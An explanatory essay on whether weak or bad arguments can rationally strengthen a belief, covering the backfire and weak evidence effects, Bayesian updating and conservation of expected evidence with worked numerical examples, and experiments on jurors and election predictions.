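# Do bad counterarguments strengthen a belief? The backfire effect, weak arguments and Bayesian updating

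## What it means for a bad argument to strengthen a belief

People sometimes hear a poor argument against something they believe and come away believing it more firmly. Names for this reaction include boomerang effect, backlash, backfire effect and weak evidence effect, and writers use them loosely. The earliest report that Guess and Coppock (2018) could find for *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* dates from 1944, when Paul Lazarsfeld, Bernard Berelson and Hazel Gaudet noted in passing that some people who resented what they read or heard had moved the opposite way. Researchers have since asked how often this happens and whether it is ever reasonable, because a listener might learn something from an opponent having no better argument.

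In *Persuasion in Parallel*, the political scientist Alexander Coppock (2019) describes an uncle who argues at Thanksgiving dinner that the United States needs a wall along its border with Mexico. His evidence is a handful of half-remembered statistics from television. A relative who already opposes the wall finds the evidence worthless, gets angry, and leaves the table "more convinced than ever" that the wall is a bad idea.

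Coppock then imagines the same holiday without the uncle, and makes up the relative's answers to three survey questions in each version, on scales from 1 to 100. Support for the wall is 2 without the uncle and 1 with him. Support for other spending on border security is 20 without him and 25 with him, because some of his bad arguments about security persuaded the relative. Liking for the uncle drops from 90 to 8. The relative feels much further from the uncle than before dinner, but almost entirely because of dislike for the uncle himself. Coppock attributes the one-point drop in support for the wall to a group cue, a signal about what sort of people hold a view, and not to the uncle's arguments. The relative likes the wall less after seeing who likes it.

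### Three claims under one description

"More convinced than ever" could describe several different changes, and evidence for one of them is not evidence for the others.

A weak argument might make people believe its conclusion less. *A Pragmatic Account of the Weak Evidence Effect* (Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins, 2022) gives the example of a juror who hears a prosecutor call a single witness with circumstantial evidence. The weak evidence effect occurs if the juror then thinks the defendant more likely to be innocent than before, rather than moving slightly towards a guilty verdict as one would expect.

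Or the belief might stay the same while the person becomes surer of it. *Consumer Conviction and Commitment* (2014), a review of research on how sure people are of their opinions, gives the example of two shoppers who reject a salesperson's pitch and end up with the same low opinion of the product. One nearly gave in and couldn't think of a good reply, while the other found the pitch easy to demolish. The idea is that the second shopper leaves with more confidence in an opinion that hasn't changed.

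The last claim concerns good arguments. For example, someone who believes that eating apricot seeds cures cancer might read a sound correction and end up more convinced that it does. Swire-Thompson, DeGutis and Lazer (2020), in *Searching for the Backfire Effect*, use the term "backfire effect" only for cases where a correction raises belief in the misconception it was meant to remove.

The apricot and juror cases look alike on a graph because belief moves the wrong way in both. They differ in the quality of the message, which matters a great deal for whether the listener has made a mistake. A juror who thinks "if that's all the prosecution has, he probably didn't do it" may be reasoning well. It is much harder to defend someone who becomes more attached to an error after hearing a good correction, though a person who thinks the source is lying could have a reason. The shopper's case differs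 from both, and a survey that records only opinions will miss it.

### Belief, attitude and certainty

A belief is something a person takes to be true, such as that a border wall would reduce crime. A probability is a natural way to express how strong a belief is. An attitude is an evaluation, such as that the wall is a good or bad thing. Some experiments on counterarguments measure beliefs and others measure attitudes, and the two may not change together.

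Druckman (2021), in *A Framework for the Study of Persuasion*, sets out a common way to connect them. An attitude is a weighted sum,

A = Σ vᵢwᵢ,

where vᵢ is how good or bad a person thinks the thing is in some respect, wᵢ is how much that respect counts, and the weights add up to 1. Druckman's example is a new housing development that someone expects to help the economy and harm the environment. Put in some invented numbers: +3 for the economy with a weight of 0.6, and −2 for the environment with a weight of 0.4. The attitude is 1.8 − 0.8 = +1.0, mildly in favour. Now an opponent makes a speech about the environment that contains no new information but gets the person thinking about it, so that each consideration now has a weight of 0.5. The attitude falls to +0.5. The person's beliefs about the development are the same as before, and a researcher who asked only about those would conclude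 that the speech did nothing.

Attitude certainty is a person's judgment about their own attitude. *Consumer Conviction and Commitment* defines it as a sense of conviction about an attitude, or how far the person thinks the attitude is correct. *Values and attitude certainty* (Blankenship, Kane and Machacek, 2022) divides it into correctness and clarity, where clarity is the sense of knowing what one's own attitude is. A person can be clear about disliking the wall and still wonder whether that is the right view. Researchers can test people's knowledge of immigration with a quiz, but to learn how certain people are, they have to ask them.

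Certainty corresponds roughly, in probability, to the amount of evidence behind an estimate. Suppose two people both think that a coin lands heads half the time, but one has seen 2 heads in 4 flips and the other 200 heads in 400. Then both watch the coin come up heads four times in a row. If each goes by the share of heads so far, the first now expects heads 75% of the time and the second 50.5%. A gain in certainty after a bad argument would work in much the same way, leaving the person's current opinion unchanged but making it more resistant to the next argument.

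### What makes an argument weak

Studies differ in what they count as a bad argument. One method is to write arguments that fall short by some independent standard. For example, saving commuters two minutes a day is a small reason to build a new bus line, while the mayor's cousin liking buses is no reason at all. Both would probably pass for weak arguments in an experiment, although a careful listener should become slightly more supportive of the line after hearing the first and no more supportive after hearing the second.

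According to *The Importance and Use of Normative Criteria to Manipulate Argument Quality*, a paper on methods in persuasion research, experimenters often classify arguments as strong or weak without an independent standard of quality. They test the arguments on a separate group of people beforehand, then label them strong if they prompt mostly favourable thoughts and weak if they prompt mostly unfavourable ones. Some of the arguments labelled weak mention consequences that are merely less attractive, while others mention consequences that don't matter to the participants. The method is also circular, because if "weak" means "makes people think of objections", it is unsurprising that weak arguments persuade badly.

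In a third method, everyone reads the same message, but the experimenter tells some participants that its arguments are strong and others that they are weak. Any difference between the groups must then come from their beliefs about the strength of the arguments they resisted. The method is not very useful for studying how people handle arguments that really are weak.

Barnett and colleagues point out that nobody can say exactly how strong an argument made in words is. Participants also bring their own knowledge of trials or public policy to the task. So when a participant's belief moves away from the conclusion of a supposedly weak argument, the participant may have seen something in the argument that the experimenter did not.

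### Compared with what?

An argument strengthens a belief if it leaves the belief stronger than it would have been otherwise, but studies use different comparisons to judge this. The choice of comparison can change the conclusion. Suppose people rate from 0 to 100 how confident they are that their town's swimming pool is worth its cost, and the average is 70. After they read a weak argument against the pool, the average is 73. A second group reads nothing and goes from 70 to 75, perhaps because the pool was in the local news that week. A third group reads a strong argument against the pool and goes from 70 to 60.

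Readers of the weak argument became 3 points more confident in their view, but they ended up 2 points less confident than the group that read nothing, so by that comparison the argument worked as intended. They were also 13 points more confident than readers of the strong argument, but that gap shows only that the strong argument was more persuasive. It can't show by itself that the weak one backfired, because both arguments may have persuaded people, or neither.

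Most definitions in the research compare hearing an argument with hearing none. Brown University (2011), announcing research by its psychologists, described the weak evidence effect as people finding a prediction less likely after weak evidence for it than if they had received no evidence. Guess and Coppock make the comparison exact by defining three potential answers for each person, which are the ones they would give after negative information, after positive information and after none. Backlash occurs if negative information leaves a person more favourable than no information would have, or if positive information leaves them less favourable. Researchers can observe only one of the three answers, because the same person can't both receive and not receive the information at the same time, so they compare the averages of randomly formed groups.

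If a group's average opinion moves away from the position the information supports, and the estimate is precise enough, at least some people in the group must have backlashed. But a minority may have backlashed even when the average moves toward that position. Guess and Coppock therefore look separately at people who began on each side of an issue, since theories of backlash predict it among those whose opinions the information contradicts.

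Comparing people's answers before and after a correction can mislead, because survey answers are partly noise. Someone who gives an unusually low answer will tend to give a higher one next time by chance, which statisticians call regression to the mean. Swire-Thompson and colleagues illustrate this with simulated answers from 30 people. They lower each person's second answer by 2.5 points, as though a correction had worked equally well on everyone. Some simulated people who started low can still end up above their first answer, and this happens more readily when the question is less reliable (a correlation of 0.40 between first and second answers, rather than 0.85). Looking only at those people would wrongly suggest that the correction had backfired.

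A group that answers the questions twice without seeing the message shows how much change to expect from noise. If researchers compare groups only after the message, the groups may have differed slightly from the start, even with random assignment, especially if they are small. Better designs compare groups and also question people both before and after the message. *Correcting vaccine misinformation*, for example, describes an experiment that questioned people before the correction, straight after it and a week later, included a group that saw no correction, and used several questions per topic to reduce noise.

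Outside the laboratory, it can be unclear which earlier point to compare a belief with. Guive, in *Updating on Bad Arguments*, an online post about a friend's unconvincing case, agreed in the comments that order matters. Learning that an intelligent friend disagrees is already some evidence for the friend's view, and hearing the friend's bad argument is then evidence against it. Whether the listener ends up more or less confident than before can depend on whether "before" means before learning of the disagreement or just before hearing the argument.

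### Bayes' rule and the likelihood ratio

None of these comparisons settles how far a belief should move. The standard answer comes from Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability about changing one's mind in the light of evidence. The probability a person gives a claim before the evidence is the prior, and the probability afterwards is the posterior. The rule is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

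posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Suppose someone thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false, so the prior odds are 1 to 1, and then sees evidence that is 1.2 times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false. The posterior odds are 1.2 to 1, and the posterior probability is 1.2/2.2, or about 55%. A ratio of 1 changes nothing, and a ratio below 1 lowers the probability.

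On this definition, a weak argument for a conclusion has a likelihood ratio only slightly above 1, so it should move a listener slightly towards that conclusion. Someone who is 70% confident in a view and hears a counterargument with a likelihood ratio of 1.2 against it should drop to 66%. On that reading, the juror who turns towards innocence has made a plain error.

But the speaker's choice of this argument over others is also evidence, in addition to the argument's content. An online essay, *Biased information as anti-information*, reproduces a discussion with a worked example. In it, arguments for a claim vary in quality around an average of 1.05 if the claim is true and 0.95 if it is false, with a standard deviation of 0.2. An advocate knows ten such arguments and presents the best four, which score 1.10, 1.09, 1.08 and 1.07. Each of these scores is more probable if the claim is true,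 and the four alone would multiply the odds by about 2.3. However, the other six must all have scored lower than 1.07, which is more probable if the claim is false. Taking both into account, the likelihood ratio is 0.40, and a listener who began at 50% should fall to about 29%. If the advocate had known only six arguments and presented the same four, the ratio would be 1.29, because only two weaker arguments would have been left out, and the listener should rise to about 56%.

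## What Bayes' rule requires after a friend's poor argument

An advocate who presents the best four of ten arguments can leave a listener less convinced, but to calculate the effect the listener has to guess how many arguments the advocate had and how much they varied. Guive reaches a similar result with far fewer assumptions. In Guive's example, the listener is fairly sure that octopuses and cuttlefish evolved their complex nervous systems separately, and gives a 10% probability to the claim that their last common ancestor was intelligent. The listener's friend Richard believes the claim. Richard is generally smart and reasonable, so the listener thinks there is a fair chance he will give a good argument. Richard then cites irrelevant evidence. Should the probability stay at 10%, or fall?

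Guive thinks the probability of a claim should fall when Richard argues for it badly. Leaving the probability unchanged seems right at first, because people can offer bad arguments for true claims too, and there may be plenty of good arguments that Richard doesn't know. Guive's reason for lowering it takes a few lines of algebra.

### Conservation of expected evidence

Let h be the claim, and let e be the event that Richard gives a good argument, meaning one that would make the listener more confident in h. The event that he doesn't is ¬e ("not e"). One or the other must happen, so

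P(h) = P(h and e) + P(h and ¬e).

The probability that two things both happen is the probability of one times the probability of the other given the first, which turns this into

P(h) = P(h|e)P(e) + P(h|¬e)P(¬e).

The left side is the prior. The right side is the average of the two posteriors the listener might end up with, each weighted by its probability. An online essay, *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, gave the equality that name. Liang's (2022) lecture notes, *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, prove it for any number of possible observations and use the economists' phrase that beliefs are a martingale (a quantity whose expected future value is its present value). Liang's informal explanation is that someone who expects more information to change their mind in a particular direction should have changed it already.

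Since P(e) and P(¬e) add up to 1, rearranging the equation gives

P(e) × [P(h|e) − P(h)] = P(¬e) × [P(h) − P(h|¬e)].

The left side is positive if a good argument would raise the claim. The right side must then be positive too, which means that P(h|¬e) is below P(h). So a listener who would have become more confident after a good argument must become less confident when none arrives. Note that ¬e doesn't mean that Richard gives a good argument *against* the claim, only that he fails to give a good one for it. The equation also fixes the size of the drop:

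fall after a bad argument = rise after a good one × P(e)/P(¬e).

Suppose the listener starts out giving the claim a 10% chance of being true, and Richard argues well with probability 0.6 if it is true and 0.2 if it is false. Out of 1,000 such conversations, the claim is true in 100, and Richard argues well in 60 of those. It is false in 900, and he argues well in 180 of those. He therefore argues well in 240 conversations, and the claim is true in 60 of them, or 25%. He argues badly in the other 760, and the claim is true in 40 of them, or 5.3%. The weighted average is 0.24 × 25% + 0.76 × 5.3% = 10%, the listener's starting probability.

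Other friends, with other invented habits, would move the same listener by different amounts.

| Friend | Chance of arguing well if the claim is true | Chance of arguing well if it is false | After a good argument | After a bad argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Richard | 0.60 | 0.20 | 25% | 5.3% |
| A poor arguer | 0.15 | 0.10 | 14.3% | 9.5% |
| A gifted talker | 0.95 | 0.85 | 11.0% | 3.6% |
| A talker whose skill has nothing to do with the truth | 0.60 | 0.60 | 10% | 10% |

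Guive writes that the update should be proportional to how likely the listener thought a good argument was, so a failure by the world expert on cephalopod evolution would matter more than one by a layman who argues badly. That is roughly right for the poor arguer, whose failure lowers the claim's probability by half a point. But the last row shows that the update also depends on whether a good argument was more likely if the claim was true than if it was false.

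### Should a bad argument change nothing?

The opposite answer has some logic behind it. Fallacy Files' *Bad Reasons Fallacy* describes the mistake of concluding that a statement is false because someone gave a bad argument for it. The site makes an exception for implausible claims, which people may fairly reject when the evidence falls short. The octopus listener doesn't commit the fallacy, because going from 10% to 5.3% leaves open that the ancestor was intelligent and that someone else could show it.

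In the blog post *Arguments*, Menon (2026) objects to the Bayesian reasoning itself. Menon proposes treating a bad argument as no observation at all, by assuming that the friend is equally likely to argue well whether or not the claim is true. The listener's probability then doesn't change, as in the last row of the table. But under the same assumption a good argument from the friend doesn't change it either, so nobody can hold that Richard's success would have been evidence and that his failure is not.

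On some subjects the assumption is reasonable. In Slate Star Codex's *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, the blogger imagines hearing a good argument that the Early Bronze Age was nothing like what mainstream historians believe. The blogger would agree that the argument makes complete sense but refuse to change position, because false arguments in this area sound just as convincing as true ones.

Menon would have the listener lower their opinion of the friend's reliability rather than their confidence in the claim. Bayes' rule usually lowers both. Suppose the listener thinks Richard is equally likely to be the capable friend in the first row or the poor arguer in the second. After a bad argument, the probability that Richard is capable falls from 50% to 46%, and the probability of the claim falls from 10% to 7.6%.

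### The argument and the choice of it

Now suppose Richard's argument includes a useful fact, a real similarity between octopus and cuttlefish nerves. The listener judges this similarity 1.2 times as likely if the ancestor was intelligent as if it was not. A listener who came across the same fact by chance in a magazine should raise their probability that the ancestor was intelligent from 10% to 11.8%.

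When Richard mentions the similarity, the listener learns both that it exists and that Richard has nothing stronger. The chance that he would have such a fact to offer is 0.6 if the claim is true and 0.5 if it is false, a likelihood ratio of 1.2. The chance that he would have nothing stronger is 0.4 if the claim is true and 0.8 if it is false, a ratio of 0.5. If the two are independent given whether the claim is true, the ratios multiply to 0.6 and the probability of the claim falls to 6.3%. If Richard had offered nothing at all, it would have fallen to 4.3%. His weak point therefore raises the probability by two percentage points, which is not enough to make up for the absence of a better one.

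How much that absence counts depends on whether Richard would have mentioned a better argument if he had one. Psychologists have modelled this question formally with reference letters. Economists have a version about sellers, which *Covert learning and disclosure* (2023) traces to papers by Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and Paul Milgrom around 1980. If sellers can prove the quality of their goods for free, the seller with the best goods will do so. Buyers then know that anyone who keeps quiet has something worse, so the second-best seller also has a reason to offer proof, and so on until only the worst stays silent. The reasoning can fail if buyers don't know what a seller is able to prove, or if proof is costly. A friend who has two minutes at a party, or who has forgotten the details of a good book on cephalopods read years ago, is much like a seller who can't easily prove anything.

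### Caplan's brilliant friend

In *The Bayesian Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2019 post on Econlib, the economist Bryan Caplan argues that when someone sends you an article in favour of a claim, you should move towards the claim only if the evidence is stronger than you expected. One of the smartest people Caplan knows regularly sends him links in support of "social justice", and Caplan thinks less of the movement as a result. He reasons that if even this friend can't defend it well, it probably has little merit.

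Caplan then asks what he should conclude if the friend stopped sending links. The friend may have given up on him, or may have run out of evidence. If listeners suspect the second, anyone who stops arguing seems to concede, so both sides have a reason to go on forever. Caplan compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does what is best for itself and both end up worse off. He suggests building a reputation for speaking only when one has something new to add, so that listeners take silence to mean "I've rested my case". A reader pointed out that people also go quiet because being on the unpopular side can hurt them socially.

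Caplan's test of "stronger or weaker than expected" is only a rule of thumb. A commenter called RPLong objected that an argument can be weaker than you expected and still be strong. Suppose a listener is 90% sure of a claim and has a brilliant friend arguing for it. The listener thinks that if the claim is true, the friend will give an overwhelming argument with probability 0.5, a solid one with probability 0.4 and a poor one with probability 0.1. If the claim is false, those probabilities are 0.05, 0.25 and 0.7. The listener thinks an overwhelming argument is the most likely of the three, but hears a solid one. The likelihood ratio is 0.4/0.25, or 1.6, so the listener's confidence should rise to 93.5% even though the argument was weaker than expected.

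Another reader, Peter Gerdes, doubted that people make their best case. He thought people post mostly with their social standing in mind, and gave abortion as a topic where social media is full of easily dismissed arguments and much better ones rarely appear. The model can account for this. If Richard offers his best case only one time in ten, and otherwise passes on a poor argument whether or not the claim is true, a bad argument lowers the probability of the octopus claim from 10% to 9.6% instead of 5.3%. On this view, Caplan was right to lower his opinion of the movement as long as he lowered it only slightly.

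Mark Z, also in the comments, questioned whether the quality of arguments is related to the truth. He thought that people who reason badly choose sides more or less at random, rather than favouring false ideas, and that on complex questions they outnumber the few who know enough to get it right. He added that clever people also adopt false ideas because those ideas are useful. Menon's argument rests on the same assumption, which seems more plausible for public debate than for a conversation with one capable friend about octopuses.

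Kevin Jackson, a commenter, noticed an odd implication of Caplan's approach. If the brilliant friend sends a mediocre link, Caplan thinks less of the cause, but if a fool sends him the same link, he should apparently be impressed that a fool could find such a good one. Jackson thought a brilliant person's mediocre argument should instead raise your opinion of the claim and lower your opinion of the person.

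Treating the link and the friend's choice of it as separate pieces of evidence resolves the first half of the puzzle. The link supports the cause by the same amount whoever sends it, and someone who gets it twice should count it once. Only the brilliant friend's failure to find anything better counts against the cause, because nobody expected the fool to find much. Jackson's own proposal is right in a different situation, where the listener has only just learned that the friend holds the view.

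### When the disagreement is itself news

Suppose the listener hears for the first time that Richard believes in the intelligent ancestor, and that he is twice as likely to believe this if it is true as if it is false. The probability of the claim rises from 10% to 18.2%. Richard then gives a poor argument with a likelihood ratio of 0.5, which lowers the probability to 10%, where it was before the conversation.

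If the listener already knew that some clever people believed the claim, learning that Richard believes it might have a likelihood ratio of only 1.2, and the claim's probability would end at 6.3%. If Richard argues poorly but has good judgment, a ratio of 2 for his belief and 0.94 for his bad argument put the probability at 17.3%, which is close to what Jackson had in mind.

A person's belief can reflect evidence that their argument leaves out. The blog post *Bad arguments as evidence* imagines a world in which many people have actually seen God. They know that saying so will get them little interest and much criticism, so they ask how eyes could have evolved instead. A listener who has never seen God hears only a crowd of people with bad arguments. In a personal example from the writer, the experience of being in forests and finding them incredible lay behind some motivated arguments for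 protecting them, but the arguments didn't mention it. The post recommends asking people how they came to their view as well as what their reasons are.

*Mistakes with Conservation of Expected Evidence*, another online essay, warns against assuming that someone who can't give a reason must be wrong. People often have good grounds that they can't put into words. The essay doesn't recommend taking everyone's unexplained hunches seriously, but it says that among people who trust each other's thinking, the usual rule that someone who gives no reason has none is likely to mislead.

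### Picking a weak opponent

These numbers apply only if the listener didn't choose Richard for being bad at arguing. Suppose ten people as capable as Richard defend the claim independently, and the listener picks the worst. At least one will argue badly with probability 0.994 if the claim is true and almost exactly 1 if it is false. Hearing that bad argument therefore lowers the claim's probability only from 10% to 9.95%, and with a hundred defenders the drop would be too small to notice. Mark Z suspected that people seek out bad opponents, perhaps without realising it, so they can tell themselves that if their enemies are this dumb, they must be right.

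Slate Star Codex's *Weak Men Are Superweapons* (2014) calls such an opponent a "weak man". A straw man is an argument nobody holds, while a weak man is real but unrepresentative, like the Westboro Baptist Church, which pickets funerals, in an atheist's case against religion. Each time an atheist defeats the Westboro Baptists, onlookers may come to doubt religion in general. Under Bayes' rule, they have no reason to if they know why the atheist chose that church. Someone else, such as an editor who prints only the silliest letters from the other side, may also choose the opponent.

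Critics' poor arguments are better evidence for a belief when someone has looked for the strongest critics. *Biased information as anti-information* reproduces a passage in which a former Mormon recalls staying in the church so long partly because its critics argued so badly. This person had looked for the most rigorous work against the church's theology, but the best they found was on the level of pointing out that horses appear in the Book of Mormon, which a believer could put down to a mistranslation. The critics' failure was therefore some evidence for the theology, but not proof, and the person later left the church.

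The number of bad arguments can also mislead. *The failure of counter-arguments argument*, a post about whether to believe arguments that AI is dangerous, holds that when capable critics keep failing to refute an argument, their failure is better evidence for it than the argument itself. One commenter objected that a hundred experts making the same flawed objection should count for little more than the first few. The author answered that this would show the experts couldn't find a better objection. The commenter replied that they may have stopped at the first one that occurred to them.

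In the octopus example, if a second friend, as capable as Richard, thinks about the question independently and also argues badly, the claim's probability falls again, from 5.3% to 2.7%. If the second friend repeats Richard's argument because both read the same magazine, the repetition was to be expected whether or not the claim is true, so the probability stays at 5.3%. If the second friend looked for something better before settling on the magazine's argument, the probability falls to somewhere between the two.

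In each of these cases the listener also has to judge that the argument is bad, and may do so only because its conclusion seems unlikely. That counts the prior twice, a problem that comes up again with studies of the death penalty.

### Bad arguments for one's own side

The same equation applies to a friend's argument. Suppose someone is 90% sure of a view and expects a friend to defend it well with probability 0.8 if it is right and 0.4 if it is wrong. A good argument would raise their confidence to 94.7%. A bad argument is three times as likely if the view is wrong (0.6 against 0.2), so it should reduce their odds from 9:1 to 3:1, or 75% confidence.

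Hardly anyone seems to become less sure of a view when a friend argues for it badly, and sometimes they have a good reason. People usually know the arguments for their own side already, and if they have read the best ones, a friend's failure to reproduce them is almost no evidence about the view. By the same reasoning, an opponent's bad argument should barely change their confidence if they have studied the opposing side equally well. Someone who becomes surer whenever opponents argue badly, but never less sure when allies do, is applying different rules to the two cases.

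### Expecting to be strengthened every time

In the octopus example, the listener has a 76% chance of hearing a bad argument and becoming more confident that the nervous systems developed separately. This is compatible with conservation of expected evidence, which rules out expecting one's probability to rise on average. *Mistakes with Conservation of Expected Evidence* points out that people can still often predict which direction it will move. Here, a 76% chance of a 4.7-point fall in the probability of Richard's claim balances a 24% chance of a 15-point rise. So someone who becomes more sure of their view after three arguments in four may be reasoning well, provided that the fourth would lower their confidence much more than each of the others raised it.

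Someone who expects *every* argument to make them surer is incoherent. *Conservation of Expected Evidence* takes its example from Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and in 1631 described their accusers' reasoning. If the accused woman fled, that proved her guilt. If she stayed, the devil had detained her, and that also proved her guilt. An accuser who knew in advance that either would count as proof should have been equally sure before she did anything. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026), an economics paper, uses the term "confirmatory updating" for beliefs that, on average, reinforce an already extreme prior, and shows how this can happen to people who don't fully trust the stated source of their evidence.

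*Posterior Probabilities* (2022), a statistics paper, notes that if a hypothesis is true, new data will on average raise its probability. If the common ancestor wasn't intelligent, the average listener to Richard ends up giving his claim a probability of 9.2% rather than 10%. If it was, the average is 17.1%. But the listener doesn't know which is the case, and weighting the two averages by 90% and 10% gives 10% again.

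In *Rational Polarization*, the philosopher Kevin Dorst disputes how widely the theorem applies. He agrees that a bad argument should ordinarily lower one's confidence in its conclusion and that standard Bayesian models forbid predictable shifts. But those models assume that rational people can always tell what their evidence supports, and he thinks some evidence is too ambiguous for that. He compares this to a word puzzle with missing letters. Someone who finds a word knows that the puzzle has a solution, but someone who doesn't find one can't tell whether there is none or they missed it.

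Looking for flaws in an opponent's case works in the same way, according to Dorst. In one of his models, a person is 25% confident in a claim and examines a supporting study with a 50% chance of containing a flaw. A quarter of the time they find a flaw, and their confidence drops to 20%. Another quarter of the time there is a flaw but they miss it, and the rational confidence is about 23%. The other half of the time there is no flaw, and the rational confidence is about 27%. The average is 24.2%, so the person can expect the examination to lower their confidence in the claim while also expecting it to make their beliefs more accurate. In the standard model, someone who found nothing would be 26.7% confident whether or not there was a flaw, and the average would be 25%.

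The difference is less than a percentage point, but in Dorst's simulations groups drift far apart over hundreds of such searches. The result relies on his claim that when people find no flaw, what they should believe can depend on whether they missed one or there was none to find, even though they can't tell which. A critic of that claim can still say that people should set aside, or at least discount, flaws they knew they were looking for.

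## Weak evidence in legal disputes and election bets

Bayes' rule allows a listener to become surer of a view after hearing a poor argument against it, if they expected a better one. Psychologists came closest to testing whether people do this with two-sided disputes. McKenzie, Lee and Chen (2002), in *When Negative Evidence Increases Confidence*, ran four experiments in which people heard one side's case and then the other's. Wojciechowski, White and colleagues (2025), in *Order Effects and the Evaluation Bias in Legal Decision Making*, describe the task as imagining being a juror in a criminal case and rating how confident you are that the defendant is guilty.

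Independent raters judged that the "weak" cases gave some support to their own side. Even so, a weak case often made participants more confident that the opposing side was right, especially when the first case was strong. For example, a juror who is 70% sure of guilt after the prosecution's case might hear a weak alibi and become 75% sure, although someone who heard only the alibi would say that it pointed slightly towards innocence. McKenzie presented the work at conferences in 1997 and 1998 under the title "That's the best you can do?", which may have been what participants were thinking.

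The alibi in this example is a counterargument to a view the juror already holds, though the juror has held it for only a few minutes.

### The standard a case has to meet

In a common model of how people revise beliefs, they start from their current belief and adjust it up or down for each new piece of evidence. Barnett and colleagues write the adjustment as

new belief = old belief + η × (s − R),

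where s is the strength of the evidence, R is the reference point the person compares it with, and η sets how far the person moves. In the simplest version R is zero, so any evidence for a claim raises belief in it. McKenzie and colleagues proposed that people use a more demanding reference point, which Barnett and colleagues call the "minimum acceptable strength". A case that supports its side but falls short of R then counts against it.

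Suppose a juror thinks there is a 30% chance that the defendant is innocent, and η is 0.5. The alibi has a strength of 0.2, on a scale from 0 (neutral) to 1 (the strongest possible evidence). If the reference point R is 0, the juror's estimate rises to 40%. If R is 0.3, the alibi falls short by 0.1 and the estimate drops to 25%. McKenzie and colleagues also describe the reference point as malleable. If a powerful prosecution raises R to 0.4, the same alibi lowers the estimate from 30% to 20%.

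McKenzie and colleagues argue that people require a case to reach some minimum strength before it raises their confidence in that side because they expect each side to present a biased summary of the evidence, like an advocate who presents only the best four of ten arguments. When a weak case was clearly unbiased, it moved confidence in the intended direction, as Bayes' rule requires.

The Bayesian equivalent of the reference point is the strength at which the likelihood ratio is 1. A juror might expect an innocent person's defence to be strong 50% of the time, middling 30% and weak 20%, and a guilty person's to be strong 10% of the time, middling 30% and weak 60%. A middling defence is equally likely either way, so it should not change the juror's belief. A weak one is three times as likely if the defendant is guilty, so it should lower a 30% chance of innocence to 12.5%.

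The finding about strong first cases is harder to reconcile with Bayes' rule. If a weak defence is three times as likely from a guilty defendant as from an innocent one, whatever the prosecution said, then it should count against the defendant whether the prosecution's case was weak or strong. The jurors' reasoning could still be sound if that ratio does depend on the prosecution's case. A defendant facing thin evidence may not bother to answer it fully, but one facing damning evidence has every reason to give the best reply available, so a weak reply then reveals more. Alternatively, the jurors may be making a mistake because a modest case looks worse next to an impressive one. The finding fits both explanations.

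The importance of a speaker with a side to defend also helps reconcile these results with research in economics. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found that people overreact to weak signals and underreact to strong ones, both in a controlled experiment and in data from betting and financial markets. Overreacting means going too far in the right direction, for example to 60% when the signal justifies only 55%. If people generally treated weak evidence as contrary evidence, one would expect to see that in these results too.

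### Averaging and the order of the evidence

Lola Lopes had already reported that people sometimes revise their beliefs in the wrong direction, and Barnett and colleagues cite her 1987 work as an early source on the weak evidence effect. In *Averaging rules and adjustment processes in Bayesian inference*, Lopes found such errors in two experiments and explained them by a strategy that amounts to averaging. Suppose someone is 80% sure that a jar contains mostly red balls, then draws a new sample that would justify only 60% confidence by itself. By Bayes' rule, the new sample multiplies the odds by 1.5, from 4 to 6, so confidence should rise to 86%. Someone who averages the two figures drops to 70%, as though the new sample were evidence against red.

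Lopes (1987), in *Procedural debiasing*, suggested that training might fix this. She broke the judgment into four steps: scanning the information, choosing which items to process first based on their importance, placing each item on the judgment scale, and adjusting a running total. One of her experiments used a focusing technique to get people to weight the samples better.

Averaging can explain why a weak argument for a view makes a person less sure of it, but not why McKenzie's jurors became surer of guilt after hearing a weak defence. Suppose a juror is 80% sure of guilt and hears a defence that alone suggests a 40% chance of guilt. An equal-weight average is 60%, and no other weighting can give more than 80%. To become surer, the juror has to treat the weak defence as evidence for the prosecution, which happens when the juror judges it against the demanding reference point.

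People's final judgments can also depend on which evidence they hear last. Bayes' rule doesn't allow this unless the order itself carries information. *A quantum probability model of causal reasoning* (2012) gives an example in which 315 physicians estimated the likelihood that a woman had an infection, starting at 0.67. Those who read her history and physical examination first went up to 0.78, then down to 0.51 after the laboratory results. Those who read the laboratory results first went down to 0.44, then up to 0.59. In both orders, each piece of evidence moved the estimates in the right direction, but it moved them further when it came second.

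Jurors seem to show the same tendency. Wojciechowski and colleagues give figures from juror experiments in which the probability of guilt was 0.72 when a weak defence followed a strong prosecution, and 0.75 when the order was reversed. If a weak defence backfires mainly when it answers a strong prosecution, one might expect the first figure to be higher. We can't tell from the final figures whether the defence raised or lowered belief in guilt when it came second, since that requires a rating taken between the cases. But the extra weight people give to whatever they heard last works against the effect McKenzie found, and may sometimes outweigh it.

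Asking for that intermediate rating can itself change later evaluations. Wojciechowski and colleagues tested judges, prosecutors, attorneys and lay people on summaries of real cases. In every group, people gave more extreme evaluations if they had already rated an earlier, opposing piece of information than if they had only read it. This effect probably doesn't account for McKenzie's result, because it should make a weak defence look more effective.

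### Betting on the 2010 election

In 2011 Philip Fernbach, Adam Darlow and Steven Sloman, psychologists at Brown University, published five experiments under the title *When good evidence goes bad*. The experiments had no opposing side. Some participants read a weak piece of evidence for a prediction, and a comparison group read the same question with no evidence.

One question, as Brown University described it, asked participants how likely it was that at least a fifth of American cars would be hybrid or electric by 2025. Some also read that a bill passed by the Senate offered buyers a $250 tax credit. They gave lower estimates than those who hadn't, although a separate group who saw only that sentence rated it as evidence for the prediction. Dye (2011) retells another example, about troops in Afghanistan, in the ABC News column *Faced With Evidence, We Still Get It Wrong*.

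Scharfenberg (2011), in *The ''Weak Evidence Effect''*, describes an election experiment run about a month before the 2010 midterms with 98 Democrats, Republicans and independents from around the country. Everyone read that elections for the House of Representatives were coming up. Some also read that Ryan Frazier, a Republican in a close race in Colorado, had won the endorsement of the *Denver Post*, the state's largest newspaper. Those who read about Frazier put the chance of a Republican win in the House at 56.3 out of 100 on average, against 64.8 for those who didn't. Other people judged the endorsement to be good news for the Republicans, which it was, though it concerned only one of 435 seats.

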